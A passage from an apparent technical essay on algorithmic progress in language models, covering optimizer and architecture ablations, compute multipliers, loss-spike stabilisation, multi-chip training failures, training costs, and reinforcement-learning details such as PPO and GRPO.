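Optimizers provide a cleaner test because researchers can swap one for another without changing the model. In 2019, You and colleagues trained BERT with an optimizer called LAMB and reported that it beat the usual one, Adam, at batch sizes of 16,384 and above. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that better-tuned Adam gave better results than LAMB in the same number of steps. At a batch size of 32,768, Adam reached a loss of 1.277 and LAMB 1.342.

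*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimizers after a fair search for each one's settings. Most of the advantages that earlier papers had reported over AdamW, a common version of Adam, disappeared. The rankings also often changed during training, so a researcher who stopped early could pick the wrong winner. The best alternatives were still modestly faster than AdamW, but their advantage shrank as the models grew, to a factor of only 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size in the study.

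These studies show that many headline methods bring smaller gains than their papers report. They are weaker evidence of how much tuning matters in a leading model, because a company may tune its own model well even if researchers tune the baselines in their papers poorly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, argues that developers' hyperparameters for the Transformer have always been close to the best, because everyone knows they matter, with the one exception of the mistaken rule about model size that DeepMind corrected in 2022. This probably overstates how well developers tune. Meta, for example, started OPT with twice GPT-3's learning rate and spent two months lowering it.

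### Five ingredients in sixteen combinations

Researchers usually measure their improvements against different baselines, so a developer combining several cannot simply add up the reported gains. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five recent changes to the Transformer in a single program, with the same data and the same amount of training. The baseline had 51 million parameters, and each run used about 300 million tokens.

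Five changes that can each be on or off make 32 combinations. Sengupta chose 16 of them so that each change was on in eight and off in the other eight, and trained each combination with two seeds. The effect of a change is the average loss of the eight combinations that include it minus the average loss of the eight that don't. A negative effect means the change helped.

| Change | First seed | Second seed |
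|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts: each token uses only a few of many small networks | −0.096 | −0.100 |
| Muon, a newer optimizer, for most of the weights | −0.049 | −0.053 |
| Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory, in place of six of the eight attention layers | −0.037 | −0.036 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 | −0.020 |
| A gate on the output of attention | +0.002 | +0.002 |

The two seeds gave very similar results. Sengupta estimated from the repeated runs that chance changes the loss of a single run by about 0.004, so four of the five effects are clearly real in this setting.

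The gate shows how testing a change by itself can mislead researchers. Adding it alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as the extra normalization did on average, but the gate had no effect when averaged over combinations with the other changes. However, Sengupta made other parts of the network narrower to keep the number of active parameters about the same, so a gate that added parameters might have helped.

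The larger gains were mostly additive, with some overlap. Gated DeltaNet lowered the loss by about 0.049 in models that used AdamW but only 0.024 in models that used Muon. Both figures rest on the assumption that interactions among three or more changes are negligible, because testing half of the combinations is not enough to separate those interactions from interactions between pairs.

Sengupta tuned the learning rate once for each optimizer and did not tune separately for each architecture, so some comparisons may still be unfair. The mixture-of-experts models also had three times as many total parameters as the dense models, though they used about the same number for each token. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of newer optimizers shrinks as models get larger, so Muon's gain at 51 million parameters may not hold for larger models.

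Before the final runs, Sengupta fixed two bugs that had appeared during development. One, in the normalization code, gave the model access at certain widths to part of the next token, which it was supposed to predict. The loss became implausibly low. Tests on narrower models had missed the error. Bugs in training code usually make a model worse, but this one could have been mistaken for a breakthrough.

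### A few changes produced most of the gain since 2012

Studies of single improvements cannot measure their combined effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated it from published results for more than 200 models. The paper concluded that the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.8 each year.

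Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models to find out which changes had produced this gain. They started with the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a standard design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token.

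They first ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. Better normalization and the switch to Adam each gave a compute multiplier of less than 2, newer ways of encoding position helped a little, and the choice of learning rate schedule hardly mattered. Together, all the changes they tested, including the Transformer, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

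Most of the missing gain, they argue, appears only in larger models. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached with a given amount of computation C:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation, C, increases. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's computation shows that the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so the advantage becomes about 2.4 times larger with every tenfold increase in computation. A Transformer without four later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, which suggests that those improvements help about equally at every size.

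Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the amount of computation that a notable model used in 2023. Because gains multiply, the shares in the table are shares of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule for model size | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
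| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

If this is right, two published ideas account for 88 percent of the progress that the study could explain. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and it could come from data, tokenizers or many small improvements that few people know about. The total to explain may also be smaller, because Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that Ho's team sampled models in a way that inflated the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten.

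However, the extrapolation is very long. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, and by a rough calculation the 2023 figure is tens of thousands of times the computation used in the largest runs. The total would fall to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller and rise to 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger. The two big changes would still account for most of the total in both cases.

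Unequal tuning affects this study too. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each design, which is fair. But each trial used only 5 percent of the recommended amount of text, and the best learning rate usually falls as training gets longer. Many teams have also worked out how to scale Transformers, while almost nobody has done so for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that an undiscovered "golden" set of hyperparameters could narrow the gap. Better tuning has already narrowed a similar gap for SGD, the plain optimizer that Adam replaced. Researchers long thought SGD was unsuitable for Transformers, until a 2025 study found that it came close to Adam with the right settings.

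The factor of 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule comes from the faulty constants in DeepMind's published formula. With the corrected constants, it is about 2.3. The total would not change, because Gundlach and colleagues obtained the Transformer's factor of 352 by dividing a larger number by 3.7. Dividing by 2.3 instead would raise the Transformer's factor to about 560.

Estimates of the Transformer's value also vary widely. One version of the analysis in *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts it at a factor of 7, or about 20 percent of the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a factor of 60, which would be about 40 percent.

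### What a rival already has

The historical shares explain little of the difference between two companies today. A company that wants to match a competitor in 2026 already knows about the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule from published papers, but it also needs to know what has improved since those papers came out.

Gundlach and colleagues show how much a measured efficiency gain depends on the starting point. Compared with LSTMs, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last, becomes about 63 percent more efficient every year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their own progress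 every few months, which would keep the starting point recent.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, started later, with the recipe for GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, while better recipes gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

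The 3.7 figure combines changes to architecture, optimizers and hyperparameters, so it doesn't separate the effect of new methods from that of tuning. Patel and Han also expect careful data selection to matter less in large models, which have room to learn from poorer text. Even so, their result suggests that whether the claim is right about performance depends on the period. From 2012 to 2023, a few ideas probably contributed more than all the details combined. Since 2019, the publicly known gains have come largely from preparing data, which developers describe poorly, and from many modest changes to the model.

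### Ten small gains and one large one

Ten separate gains of 10 percent make training about 2.6 times as efficient (1.1¹⁰). A developer who collects them does better than one who only adopts mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate makes training twice as efficient. But it would take about 46 such gains to equal the Transformer's advantage at the scale of 2017, which they estimate at a factor of 77, and about 62 to equal its advantage at the scale of 2023, which they estimate at a factor of 352.

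Gains multiply in this way only if they are independent. Two changes that both make training steadier may fix the same problem, in which case the second adds little. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the individual gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the combined model reached only 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the expected gain was missing. Ten gains of 10 percent that overlapped to the same degree would give a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.6.

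Gains overlap less when they come from different parts of the process. Patel and Han found that better data helped old and new recipes about equally, and adding the two effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. The effects of Sengupta's five changes also mostly added up, and together they lowered the loss by about 0.20. If the loss in that experiment fell with computation as it did for Gundlach's Transformers, the five changes had the same effect as using about three times as much computation. That assumption is rough because the training text was different.

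Small gains are also hard to find. On the same assumption, a 10 percent gain in efficiency would lower the loss in Sengupta's experiment by about 0.017. The difference between two runs varies by chance by about 0.005, so one run of each version would probably be enough to detect that gain. A 3 percent gain would lower the loss by only 0.005, and a developer would need about four runs of each version to be fairly confident it was real. Thirty independent gains of that size would together multiply efficiency by 2.4, but a developer without the computing power for repeated runs would miss many of them and adopt some changes that do nothing.

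### Progress in the newest models

Most of this evidence comes from small models and public methods. For leading models, outsiders can usually estimate only the overall rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale to compare models that never took the same tests. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with the earlier estimate of 2.8-fold. A sixfold improvement could come from about 19 independent gains of 10 percent, or from two or three ideas that each double efficiency.

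Estimates can be much higher when they measure how quickly later developers match a given capability. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates this kind of progress at a factor of 16 to 60 per year. A commenter objected that a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. The commenter thought these models' developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with less.

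Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had clarified. A commenter in the same discussion points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

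Kaplan's statement could apply to new ideas or to details, because "algorithmic progress" in this debate usually means any improvement that does not come from more computation, which can include better data and better tuning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said Anthropic considers its training more efficient than its competitors', though he acknowledged that the company cannot see their data. If he is right, the difference probably comes from something unpublished, since all these companies can read the same papers, but it could be one good idea or many small improvements such as data filters.

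Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The loss curve shows when the models improved but not why, because larger models, better training text or a new method could each produce the same curve.

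Pretraining loss also misses much of the recent progress. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which have almost identical pretraining losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to large-scale reinforcement learning, which has its own engineering details. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation.

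### Ideas that need their details

Much of the argument over ideas and details depends on how people classify particular changes. The Chinchilla rule is an idea, judging by the paper that announced it, but it corrects a setting, the ratio of text to parameters. Counting it as a detail would lower the share of ideas in Gundlach's table from 88 to 72 percent. Each of Sengupta's five ingredients was the main method of an earlier paper but could be a single line in a technical report on a new model.

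Crediting a gain to either an idea or a detail is also misleading when the idea doesn't work without the detail. Mixture of experts gave the largest improvement in Sengupta's study. The idea fits in a sentence, but to make it work, Sengupta needed a rule that steers tokens towards neglected experts, with a step size that drops to a tenth after 1,000 steps, and a small penalty for using the experts unevenly. The second bug was in this part of the program. When the scores of the chosen experts were extremely small, the program squared a tiny number, rounded it to zero and produced invalid gradients. An algebraically equivalent formula fixed this.

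Removing the experts in an ablation would eliminate the whole gain. If the bug had ruined the run, removing only the better formula would eliminate it too. Both results would be correct, but the shares attributed to the experts and the formula would add up to 200 percent. The formula would have been useless without the idea, and someone who knew only the idea would still have had to find the formula.

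Compute multipliers also leave out the value of changes that make larger runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues found that better normalization gave a modest gain in efficiency, but they note that it also makes training more stable. Patel and Han argue that research on architectures helped mainly by letting developers use more computation, because it kept gradients from exploding and made better use of the chips' memory. An ablation on a small model that would have trained well anyway would show a multiplier close to 1 for such a change, even though a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might not finish training without it.

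## Keeping a large training run stable and the machines busy

Much of the engineering behind a large model goes into just finishing the training run. Developers have to stop the loss from diverging and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks while some of them break.

### Why the loss diverges

Suppose a parameter is a distance x from its best value, and the loss near that value is ½hx², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is hx, so one update with learning rate η moves the parameter to a distance of

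x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x.

If the learning rate η times the curvature h is greater than 2, the parameter overshoots the minimum and ends up farther from it than it started, and the next update overshoots by more. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes research in which the curvature rose during training until it passed this limit. The loss then jumped, the parameters moved to a flatter region, and training continued. This may be why many loss spikes pass by themselves.

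The Adam optimizer has a similar limit and another weakness. It divides each gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If a parameter's gradients have been tiny for a while and a large one arrives, the average is still small, so the update is far too big. Developers can make the average adapt faster. They can also clip large gradients before Adam uses them, which limits the damage from one batch but doesn't fix the slow average.

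Activations, the numbers that layers pass to one another, can also grow until a few extreme values dominate. Many recent models multiply two projections of the same input in each feed-forward network, so doubling the input can quadruple the output. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a 209-billion-parameter model, attributes most of the model's loss spikes to such outliers and to low numerical precision. The developers found the outliers in the last three layers, where 99 percent of activations were below 10. Partway through the run, they capped the two projections at 16. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the cap.

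Very large attention scores make it hard for a model to learn. The model compares two tokens by multiplying a query vector from one with a key vector from the other, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the queries and keys all become ten times longer, the scores become 200 and 100, and the first token gets practically all the weight. The softmax is then saturated, which means that small changes in the scores have almost no effect, so the model gets little gradient to correct itself with. QK-norm prevents this by keeping queries and keys at a standard length. According to *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, traced their spikes to the scores in certain parts of attention and used a method called QK-clip instead of QK-norm.

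The scores that the model gives to possible next tokens can also lose precision when they all drift together, as they tend to under Adam. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) explains why. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences matter. But between 128 and 256, the bfloat16 format can represent only whole numbers. Scores of 3.1 and 3.4 make the second token 35 percent more likely than the first. After a drift of 200, they become 203.1 and 203.4, which both round to 203, making the two tokens equally likely.

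Chen and colleagues trained small models with the output layer at three levels of precision. The scores grew in all of them, but the model with the least precise output layer diverged first, one with mixed precision diverged later, and the one with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable. Developers can also add a penalty called z-loss, usually

0.0001 × (log Z)²,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If log Z starts near zero, a drift of 200 adds 4 to the loss, more than the entire loss of a good model, so training pushes the scores back.

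Switching to bfloat16 fixed the overflow that probably ruined BLOOM's trial run, but its coarse rounding caused other problems. InfiX-V1's developers used bfloat16 for most calculations but kept a few sensitive ones in 32 bits, including the count of tokens sent to each expert, because bfloat16 cannot represent every whole number above 256.

Engineers often suspect that the training text causes spikes, and some go back to an earlier copy of the model and skip the batches that came just before the spike. Chen and colleagues found that this only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes, but the model learned less well. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on six fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its models with 7 and 32 billion parameters read identical batches in the same order, but the engineers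 had to rewind the smaller one 43 times and the larger one 13 times, so a batch may set off a spike, but only in a model that is already vulnerable.

### Which failures show up in small models

Repeating a failed large run many times to find the cause is too expensive. Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that some training failures of large models also appear in small ones when the learning rate is high enough. They reproduced both saturated attention and diverging output scores, and the fixes used in large models worked in the small ones too. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at an extremely high learning rate of 0.3.

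The researchers also predicted a failure. Every model whose largest attention score passed about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models, which implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that value at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained a model of that size at that rate without QK-norm, it diverged.

The same experiments revealed a problem with one of Adam's default settings. Adam adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by. Gradients shrink as models grow, and in the largest model they were about as small as this constant, which made the updates too small. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. InfiX-V1's developers used 10⁻¹⁵, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 10⁻²⁰. The setting is easy to miss in a report, and leaving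 the software's default in place produces no error message.

Wortsman and colleagues did not study fast loss spikes, which are usually temporary. Small models can reproduce some failures that occur late in training. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends, and some looked stable for most of the run before diverging for good. Each run used less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. But the team used high learning rates and no weight decay to trigger the failure, so a developer cannot use the experiment to predict whether a particular large run will fail.

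### Splitting a model over thousands of chips

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 chips. For each parameter, the training program stores the parameter itself and Adam's two running averages. At four bytes each, these come to 4.9 terabytes, which would fill 61 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory before the model had read any text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes four ways of dividing the work, which Meta used together:

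- Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix over several chips. They must exchange results inside every layer, so they usually need to be in the same server.
- Context parallelism splits a long input into sections.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, which pass results along like an assembly line.
- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a different part of the batch and then combines their gradients. It tolerates the slowest connections.

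A pipeline leaves chips idle while the first results travel down the line and the last ones drain out. Meta gives the idle time, as a fraction of working time, as

(P − 1) / (V × M),

where P is the number of groups in the line, V the number of separate blocks of layers each group holds, and M the number of pieces into which the batch is cut. With four groups, two blocks each and ten pieces, the chips are idle for 15 percent as long as they work. With five pieces the figure is 30 percent.

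The K2 team, whose chips had 141 gigabytes of memory each, used no pipeline because it expected the idle time to outweigh the memory savings. The best arrangement depends on memory, network and batch size, so a developer with different machines gains little by copying Meta's. Meta wrote programs to estimate the memory use and speed of each arrangement. It also checked whether different arrangements gave the same loss, as they should, and found several numerical errors that had made training less stable.

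Utilisation measures how efficiently a training run uses its chips. It is the operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the chips' theoretical maximum. Meta reached 38 to 43 percent, excluding downtime, which it counts separately. Raising utilisation from 30 to 40 percent cuts training time by a quarter.

### When machines break

In 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 were unexpected and came about every three hours. At that rate, a single chip would run for almost six years between interruptions, so a laboratory with a hundred chips could nearly ignore a problem that dominates a run of this size. About 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Meta attributes 58.7 percent to the chips and their memory, but the counts it reports for them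 add up to 268 of 419, or 64 percent.

The number of chips does not fully determine the failure rate. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another figure from Meta, an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, such jobs would have averaged about 49 hours between failures.

Because the chips work in step, one failure can stop them all. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so the average interruption can have taken up at most 17 minutes. In that time Meta had to find the fault, restart, and repeat the work done since the last saved copy. Software did nearly all of this, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Detection alone can use up most of the 17 minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a standard training program waits about ten minutes before it reports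 a crashed network card, while ByteDance's own checks find one in 30 seconds. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a smaller team's run on 480 chips, which had a hardware fault almost every week. The engineers kept four spare servers, and after a fault they swapped one in and restarted from the latest saved copy.

Some faults produce no error message. A damaged chip may return wrong numbers, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta blamed it for six of its interruptions, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini's training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that over three months ByteDance detected 38,236 failures with a clear signal and 5,948 without one. ByteDance looks for the second kind by checking for sudden jumps in the loss and the gradients. An engineer who sees such a jump therefore has to consider a broken chip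 as a possible cause, along with the training text, the settings and the architecture.

### Marin 32B: a known cure, applied late

Meta's Llama 3 run had few loss spikes and needed no intervention to stop the loss from diverging. The Marin project had more trouble in 2025 when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a similar architecture. It reused the recipe from its stable 8-billion-parameter model, but the larger model's loss spiked far more often. The team showed the loss curve to outsiders, some of whom said the run was doomed while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team kept going because the loss recovered quickly each time and the model was well ahead of the team's smaller ones for the same amount of computation.

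After 56,400 steps, the team lowered the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2, roughly the usual size of the gradients. Later it limited any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. An outside researcher also suggested a rule from the OLMo project for skipping the worst updates, which the team adopted. For several thousand steps, the team accidentally left the limit on updates switched off. The spikes became milder, but nothing the team had tried by step 80,000 could prevent them.

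The team then rebuilt the optimizer state from the last good checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand steps. Next it tried the Muon optimizer, but the loss eventually rose again. Finally, it added QK-norm to the network, kept the existing weights, and warmed up the learning rate again. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not spike again.

By then the model had been trained on 2.7 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations, more than all of GPT-3's training. The fix, QK-norm, saved nearly all of that work and had been public for two years. The team had known about it but left it out because the 8-billion-parameter model and a trial with 70 billion parameters had both been stable without it. The team could not have learned from any paper whether this particular run would need it.

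The cause is still not entirely clear. Marin's peak learning rate was 7 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times the rate the K2 team later used for a model of the same size, though K2's batches were somewhat smaller. Marin's developers think QK-norm may be unnecessary with the right settings, since Llama 3 apparently didn't use it.

Another problem looked like instability, but the team concluded that the data had changed and not the model. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test text did not change. The program had shuffled its text by moving document x to position (ax + b) mod N, which takes little computation but can leave related documents close together. The team replaced the formula, removed some benchmark questions that had slipped into the mathematics data, and repeated the final stage of training. The discarded attempt at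 that stage had used 1.1 trillion tokens, a sixth of the number used to train the finished model. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a single researcher kept the run going on most days.

### Deciding how far to go back

The K2 team published logs of 58 training runs and an analysis of the spikes. In the table, a rollback means returning to a copy older than the most recent one. The "discarded" column counts spikes in stretches of training that the engineers later erased by going back.

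| Model | Spikes in the final run | Discarded spikes | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, mixture of experts, first phase | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, mixture of experts, second phase | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The final loss curve of the largest model shows 83 spikes in the first phase, but the engineers faced 267. Most reports print only the final curve or no curve at all.

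Part of the response was automatic. Every half hour, a program checked the recent losses of the largest model. If ten in a row were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, it restarted training from the last copy saved before the losses rose. These thresholds are easy to publish but useless for another model, because the normal loss depends on the data.

Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Training resumed ten times from step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within four steps. The run got through only after a rollback to step 196,000, which meant repeating 117 billion tokens, more than a third of the number GPT-3 was trained on. Spikes soon returned, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 worked. The team had deliberately set no limit on restarts from the same saved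 copy. It treats repeated restarts as a sign that the copy is bad, and leaves an engineer to decide how far to go back. While the chips sit idle, the engineer has to choose a point early enough to avoid another series of failures without repeating more training than necessary.

Gradients give little warning of a loss spike. Marin's developers noticed that unusually large updates always came before their spikes. The K2 team also counted large gradients that were not followed by a spike, and found a useful signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when it may already have begun.

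Developers have since automated some of this judgement. In an earlier project, *K2-V2* (2025), engineers rolled back training only for wide, "malignant" spikes. DeepSeek found that its spikes recurred even after rollbacks, and that the choice of experts seemed to make the outliers worse. It began using a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose the experts. Because this slows training by about 20 percent, a program turns it on temporarily after a spike. DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why the method works, but other developers can still use it.

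### What skill is worth in computing power

Failed runs, idle chips and repeated steps all cost money. Ben Cottier's formula shows how much a skilled team can save:

Budget = K × Q × C × D / U.

Q is the number of operations the final run needs, and C is the list price per operation on chips working at full speed. D is the share of the list price that the developer pays, and U is utilisation. K is the total computation for the project, including trials and failures, divided by the computation for the final run.

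In 2022, renting an A100 cost about $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ operations, so GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations would have cost about $816,000 (Q × C). The table shows what three budgets would allow.

| | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (U) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total computation / final run (K) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of list price (D) | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Cost | $0.98 million | $2.86 million | $8.57 million |

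A budget of $1 million leaves little room for error. The team must reach a utilisation of 0.5. Cottier knew of only one project that had done so, Google's PaLM, and a stricter measure put even that at 0.46. The team's experiments and failures can use no more computation than the final run, and it must own its chips, which Cottier assumed would cost 70 percent less than renting them. If the experiments and failures used twice as much computation as the final run, the bill would rise to $1.47 million. With $10 million, the team can waste more than two-thirds of its chips' capacity, use four-fifths of its computation on experiments and failures, rent with an ordinary one-year discount, and still have over a million dollars left. Cottier thought that four people with two years of combined experience of billion-parameter models could manage this.

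The expensive project costs 8.75 times as much as the cheap one, but not all of the difference comes from skill. A factor of 2.1 comes from D, which depends mainly on whether the developer owns a data centre. Cottier included D because skilled teams tend to work for companies that own one. K and U together account for the remaining factor of 4.2, which comes almost entirely from engineering and experience. By comparison, the Chinchilla rule would have saved a factor of 1.6 on a model like GPT-3.

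The factor of 4.2 is based on Cottier's guesses about what beginners and experts achieve, and the teams behind GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and BLOOM varied less than that. EleutherAI reached a utilisation of 0.38 and a K of about 1.5, though it had already trained similar smaller models, and one of its researchers told Cottier that it had probably been lucky. Meta's OPT reached a utilisation of 0.47 at its best, with a K of about 2. If carbon emissions are a fair guide to computation, BLOOM's K was about 2.7. All three teams finished their models, so this comparison leaves out any group that used up its budget on runs that diverged, which would have had the highest K.

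## Reinforcement learning: rebuilding reasoning models

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a mathematical argument, but it often makes a mistake and continues without correcting it. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and check their work before they answer. The procedure can be described in a paragraph, but a group that followed DeepSeek's published method in early 2025 at first scored far below DeepSeek. Researchers who train programs to play games and control simulated robots had already run into the same difficulty.

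### What the PPO paper left out

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the program that chooses actions. A large update based on a few lucky actions can ruin it, so researchers limit how much each update can change the policy. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, does this with an explicit constraint. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, uses clipping, which stops rewarding increases in an action's probability once the action is, say, 20 percent more likely than it was before the update.

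*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO to optimizations that appeared only in the code or that researchers had described as minor additions. A reader of the PPO and TRPO papers would naturally credit PPO's clipping, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PPO did just as well in the 2020 experiments with clipping turned off, and TRPO matched it once it had the same additions. The survey also describes a study of 250,000 trained agents, in which three choices explained most of the variation in results: rescaling what the agent observes, the type of random starting weights, and lowering the learning rate during training.

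*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) begins with a student named Jon, who reads the PPO paper, finds it "pretty straightforward," and soon writes a program that balances a pole on a cart. The post then lists the 37 details he would need to reproduce PPO's results on harder tasks. Because results can depend on such details, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the implementation as part of the algorithm.

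One of the most damaging mistakes in a pole-balancing game is to treat reaching the time limit as if the pole had fallen. The game can end because the pole falls or because the program stops it after a fixed number of steps with the pole still upright. If the code assumes no future reward in both cases, the policy learns that a balanced pole is worthless just before the limit. A similar problem later arose in training language models, when answers were cut off at a length limit.

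### Training on answers that a program can check

To train a model on mathematics, developers need questions with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each question, and a program checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in solutions that reach the correct answer and lowers it for those in the others. Nobody has to write solutions or mark individual steps, but because the program checks only the final answer, training also reinforces bad steps in solutions that happen to end correctly.

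PPO normally compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, which is often about as large as the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in February 2024, does without this network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If answer i receives the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

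Suppose the model writes 16 answers. Four are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the other 12 receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table gives the same calculation for other groups.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
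|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the question. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so a program needs a small constant in the denominator, which DeepSeek's formula leaves out.

Training changes the model to increase

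(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

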